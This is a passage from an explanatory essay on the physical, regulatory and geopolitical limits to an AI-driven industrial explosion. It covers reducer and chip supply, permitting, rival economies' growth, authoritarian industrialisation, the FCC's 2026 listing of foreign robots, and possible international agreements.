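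The precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint, is the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin quickly but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers. The design that Denain and Rivière use has six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. This assumes that robot makers could buy the entire supply.

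Denain and Rivière expect this cap to rise. Reducers need to be accurate to micrometres, not nanometres like computer chips, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Chinese firms are investing heavily, accept low profits and work close to their suppliers and customers. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums, and think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. If that larger increase took place between their April 2026 report and the end of 2030, output would double every 11 to 17 months. But more dexterous hands could use up much of the gain, since Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand.

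They estimate that if the surge came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those numbers are large for one industry but small for the world economy, so gear reducers and construction time look like more serious limits than staff.

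### Computer chips

Robots also need computers to control them, and it is harder to increase production of the most advanced chips than of gears. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It can make about 65 a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. The article argues that this bottleneck would remain even if AI did all the engineering and planning, partly because ASML depends on specialised suppliers. The argument assumes there are no humanoid robots, so it applies better to the early stage of an industrial explosion, when AI directs human workers, than to full automation.

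In a similar exchange, a commenter on Binder's essay thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling physical capital, though probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. The commenter doubted that money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder conceded that he had not looked into chips in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck.

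A part's small share of cost is weak evidence that it won't run short. Robot makers can't do without reducers or chips, however little each one costs. Binder's estimate also applies to an economy that has already expanded its chip industry, whereas the commenter was asking how that expansion would happen. Until it does, ASML's output limits production of the most advanced chips. Another participant in the discussion suggested that older kinds of chip, which don't need EUV machines, would be easier to scale up. How much that would help depends on how well robots and AI could run on them.

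### Rules that require human labour

Some rules slow automation rather than construction, by requiring people to keep doing work that machines could do. US rail safety regulations, for example, require railways to have people inspect the track at fixed intervals. Sensors on ordinary trains can now detect faults in track geometry, and several railways have tested them under waivers from the Federal Railroad Administration. Reason Foundation reports that defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles of inspected track during the pilots. The rail industry then asked for a waiver for all railways, but the agency had not acted on the request by late October 2025.

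The rule let railways use the sensors but stopped those without a waiver from reducing manual inspections, which removed much of the reason to buy them. Reason Foundation campaigns for deregulation, and the figures come from pilot data submitted to the regulator. Some manual inspection might continue even without the rule, because the sensors can't check the places where trains switch tracks. Those places and other special sections accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the non-geometry defects that human inspectors found.

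A rule like this limits the railways to as much track as they have inspectors for. The limit would be loose if automation elsewhere freed many people to retrain as inspectors.

### What today's figures cannot show

All these figures come from an economy that is short of labour, where people prepare applications, study grid connections and redesign rejected projects. AI could speed up much of this work. SUGAR's vendor says in EnergyNow (2026) that several regions already use the program to automate grid connection studies, saving significant time. Zapatka and Landau's data come from PermitAI, a US government laboratory's project to speed up federal permitting with AI. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers, engineers and factory workers throughout, and mostly set aside robots building robots.

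Nobody can yet say how much time AI would save. The official review times include pauses caused by applicants, agencies or Congress, and agencies have not consistently recorded when work stopped. Some waits also don't depend on the amount of work. Opponents will have 150 days to sue however quickly a developer wrote the application, and a county can refuse a factory it doesn't want however good the proposal is. Opponents could also use AI to prepare their objections.

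The figures may also understate future delays, because they reflect today's number of projects and level of public opposition. If industry doubled every year, permit applications might also roughly double each year, and no existing record shows how long approvals would take under that load.

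## Would governments keep the limits in place?

Permits, refusals and grid rules can slow an industrial explosion only while governments keep them in force. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the spread of robots, but he thinks competition would make it very hard to stop. A country that allowed full automation would be far richer within a few years. If one US state banned the robots, builders would move to another, since they could work almost anywhere. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base, and with it more weapons. Even if both countries refused, they would have to keep robots and advanced AI out of every other country, and the temptation to allow them would never fade. Binder concludes that someone would allow them.

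One permissive government is enough to start an industrial explosion, but Binder's argument doesn't show how fast it would go. The speed depends on how large that country is, whether it can get the machines and chips it needs, and how its rivals respond.

### Would large gains overcome the rules?

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), debated whether advanced AI would cause explosive growth, which they defined as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, lasting at least a decade. That rate is about 20 per cent a year, which doubles the economy every 3.8 years and is much slower than Forethought's forecast. Clancy, an economist, put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Besiroglu, an AI researcher, put it at 65 per cent if AI automates most human tasks.

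Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation, though no single one would be decisive. His regulatory examples include planning permission, environmental assessments, clinical trials, aviation approvals and professional licences. He thought governments would eventually update these rules, but slowly, because democratic policymaking is messy.

Besiroglu agreed that regulation might keep growth close to historical rates. He noted that regulation had arguably held back nuclear energy, human genetic modification and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. But he argued that AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give people a much stronger reason to remove the rules or get around them. He thought it was hard to be confident either way.

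Nuclear power is the closest of Besiroglu's examples to an automated factory, because it needs large sites and produces something every industry uses. Several rich countries have kept reactors slow and expensive to build for decades, even while China built them faster. Those countries could burn gas or coal instead, so they gave up less by refusing reactors than they would by refusing full automation. But even a large gain may not loosen a rule, because the profits from a new reactor go to its owner, while the official who approved it may take the blame for an accident. The gain changes the official's decision only if someone with power over the official wants it badly enough.

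Clancy also objected that the prediction that governments will remove the rules assumes AI will be as powerful as Besiroglu expects. If other bottlenecks keep the gains small, governments will face less pressure to do so. Binder's argument has the same weakness, because governments would have little reason to copy a permissive country if power shortages and building delays kept its growth modest.

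*Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts regulation among the strongest arguments against such growth. It concludes that regulation could delay AI's economic effects, but probably not indefinitely, and puts the odds of economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year this century at slightly better than even. Besiroglu was Epoch's associate director at the time of the debate, so the review is not an independent second opinion.

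Both sources rely partly on the falling cost of AI. Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60 per cent a year. At that rate it would fall ten-thousandfold in ten years, so hobbyists could afford today's largest projects and a ban would be very hard to enforce. This argument is good for software but weak for heavy industry, because nobody can build a steelworks in secret, and it would still need land, ore and a power line however cheap AI became. Epoch itself notes that governments could enforce limits on large training runs because of their physical footprint, and factories have a much larger one.

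Epoch also considers the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which it regards as the closest precedents, and finds little evidence that regulation could have done more than delay their effects. These are only two cases, and neither involved anything like modern planning law.

### Could production move?

Moving a project to another country is harder than moving it to another county, because no country makes everything an industrial economy needs. Davidson discusses this problem in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, mainly using the example of computer chips, whose production depends on steps carried out in many countries. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. As an illustration, Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut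 every country's output to a third.

Governments that control a scarce input can therefore slow an industrial explosion in a country that has allowed it. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips. Binder mentions that the country also placed temporary export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. But restricted goods tend to get through controls like these. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining even one copy of a robot or chip, which they could take apart and study.

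He also expects production to spread even if the United States leads in AI. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. American AI might, for example, teach German workers to build robots in German factories. This supports Binder's claim that many governments would have the chance to allow production, though their countries would also depend on each other for supplies.

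A permissive country could start small and still catch up with a larger rival. If its economy were a tenth of the size of the rival's and doubled every year while the rival's doubled every two years, it would catch up in under seven years. At a hundredth of the size, it would need about 13 years. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that even a small nation with a long enough lead in AI could outgrow everyone else, as long as other countries did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Those are large exceptions, because countries that wanted to preserve the limits could attack or impose an embargo.

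### What unequal limits would do to the balance of power

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and each would double every year without regulation. The table shows their sizes after six years under different rules.

| Rules | Economy A | Economy B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits in either | 64 | 64 | 50% |
| Both double every two years | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Only B doubles every two years | 64 | 8 | 89% |
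| B starts two years late, then doubles every year | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| B doubles every two years for three years, then every year | 64 | 23 | 74% |

Uniform limits greatly reduce growth in both economies but leave their relative size unchanged. If only B keeps its limits, A is eight times B's size after six years and 64 times after twelve. A one-off delay of two years leaves B at a quarter of A's size, but the ratio then stays constant. Binder is describing this last case when he writes that a two-year head start means four times the production.

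The last row shows what happens if B's government waits to see how A fares before changing its mind. After one year A is only 41 per cent larger, so B would have some warning. If B drops its limits after three years, it stays at about a third of A's size.

In these examples the gap comes entirely from different rules. Davidson considers a case where a lead grows even under identical rules, because growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. His equation is

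*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size. If *k* is 0.1 and two separate economies start at 1 and 0.5, they reach 10 and about 0.9 after nine years, so a twofold lead becomes elevenfold.

Davidson then qualifies this result. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. But countries that are behind can copy technology instead of inventing it. He tentatively concludes that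 the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, and that the most likely candidate is a group of allies extending today's chip controls.

The notes to Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill list as a topic why having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But the US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, or three doublings, and American technology is not 90 years ahead, so size alone doesn't produce such a lead. A larger economy can still build more weapons of the same kind, which is the advantage Binder stresses. However, a country with nuclear weapons might tolerate a large gap in other weapons and therefore face less pressure to abandon its limits.

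### Would authoritarian governments move faster?

According to the same notes, Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a "structural advantage" in an industrial explosion. They considered whether these regimes could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do, but win the race to industrial dominance. The episode list for Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* (2026) dates the conversation to January 2026. In March, the economist Phil Trammell discussed on the podcast whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

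The best historical evidence comes from Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), who studied most of the world's countries over about 200 years in *Regimes and Industrialization*. They argue that autocrats have stronger reasons to industrialise than democratic leaders do, because industrial policy rewards the small elites who keep them in power and because they worry more about wars and revolts. Autocrats can also use force against opponents, and seizing land for a factory is quicker and cheaper than buying it from thousands of owners and fighting community and environmental groups in court.

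To test this, Gerring and colleagues used four measures of industrialisation: rail freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing's share of the economy. They scored each country's democratic history as a running total in which recent years count slightly more than earlier ones. They compared each country with itself over time, so that fixed differences such as coal deposits would not distort the result, and controlled for worldwide trends, income and population.

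Autocracies industrialised more on all four measures, although the result for iron and steel could be due to chance. Gerring and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with two hypothetical harsh autocracies, one of which becomes about as democratic as 1950s Britain and stays so for ten years. Fifteen years after the change, the country that remained an autocracy would have about 49 per cent more rail freight, and manufacturing's share of its economy would be about three percentage points higher. They reached the same overall conclusion in the version published in *World Development* in 2022.

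This supports the idea of an authoritarian advantage, but a much smaller one than is assumed in the table. A 49 per cent gap over 15 years means one country's freight grew about 2.7 per cent a year faster than the other's. An eightfold gap in six years requires a difference of about 41 per cent a year. The advantage might be larger under full automation, since labour would no longer limit growth and permission would matter more. However, the study does not show that autocracies grow richer faster. According to the study, some industrial policies fail badly, as in Mao's Great Leap Forward, and democracies seem to do better at education and productivity.

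The study also contains an example that fits Binder's argument. In nineteenth-century Japan, fear of foreign armies may have been the main reason the government built arsenals, shipyards and modern factories.

### Rivalry can add restrictions

Competition between states can tighten rules as well as loosen them. On July 28, 2026, the United States closed its market to new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids. The communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added them to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and new models on the list cannot get it. The official reasons were that relying on foreign robots makes supply chains vulnerable, and that hackers or foreign governments could take control of the robots or use them to spy on people.

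The rule applies to robots from any foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes it as widely understood to target China. It also covers warehouse and delivery robots, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). Companies can keep selling models the FCC had already authorised, and the rule doesn't restrict federal agencies. The Department of War can approve exceptions, though Sidley considers this route harder than the equivalent for other recently listed goods. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed the same month would go further and stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*.

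These limits restrict which robots Americans can buy, not how many American factories can make. If domestic manufacturers fill the gap, the limits cause a one-off delay. Until they do, American firms lose access to new Chinese models, including cheap ones. The FCC also listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, so the same policy could make new electricity supply more expensive.

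In *The FCC was right to ban Chinese robots*, Kabir (2026) supports the decision but thinks protection will only gain time. Kabir runs an American robotics company that could benefit from the ban. He says Chinese factories have more than two million industrial robots, about five times the American total.

The ban fits Binder's view that governments will treat robots as a source of national power. But it makes the last step of his argument less certain. If the main producers ban each other's robots, and perhaps later restrict exports, a small country that lifts its limits may struggle to get enough machines to begin.

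### Could states agree to hold back?

An agreement would avoid much of the competitive pressure, because limits that apply equally leave the balance of power unchanged. Davidson gives another reason states might want an agreement. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that no group may outgrow the rest. Davidson doubts that this prospect would restrain a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or a single country whose government could stop parts of it from breaking away.

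At first, an agreement might need to include only the few countries that control advanced chips and the machines that make them, although Binder objects that it would have to cover every country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought work, proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent a concentration of power. That would also give several governments a way to hold back a country that broke an agreement. Their control would weaken as other countries learned to make the same equipment.

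Cheating would be easier to detect in heavy industry than in software, because mines, smelters and power plants are hard to hide. In the worked example, a country that secretly returned to annual doubling would be only 41 per cent ahead after a year, giving inspectors time to notice. Hadshar and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed on Forethought's podcast how AI might inspect weapons without revealing confidential information, and similar methods might work for factories. MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. These are researchers' proposals, and a government would still have to trust its rivals to accept inspection when they had a chance to pull ahead.

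### Public opposition and political power

Public unease doesn't always produce stricter rules. Local campaigns against data centres spread across the United States in 2026, but President Trump signed the law that loosened federal permitting. The campaigns also don't show how people would vote on a robot factory that was expected to make cheap goods.

Organised groups can turn unease into binding limits. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that US dockworkers won protections against fully automated equipment, and suggests that a large enough coalition of lawmakers could stop a wave of automation. But governments also have reasons to want robots. CIGI's *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies* points to ageing populations, strained health systems and rearmament.

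The public might also lose some of its power to demand limits. Binder argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil revenue can often ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position. Besiroglu warned that the owners of automated industry might come to shape regulation, and that AI could help governments suppress protests. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

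If voters lost power as automation made governments less dependent on their work and taxes, limits that depend on voters would weaken. But voters would lose power only after much of the growth had happened, so this can't explain how builders would get past the first rounds of permits. Limits imposed early, while governments still need workers and taxes, would have the most public support.

Power could also shift from governments to a company. Davidson considers an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and tries to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would succeed in nine months. At his estimate of one doubling a year, it would need about nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. He thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later judged it more plausible if an intelligence explosion came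 first. A company growing that fast would need new sites and power supplies every month, which would give a government many chances to refuse. Davidson expects the company to lobby hard against intervention and try to make the government dependent on its services.
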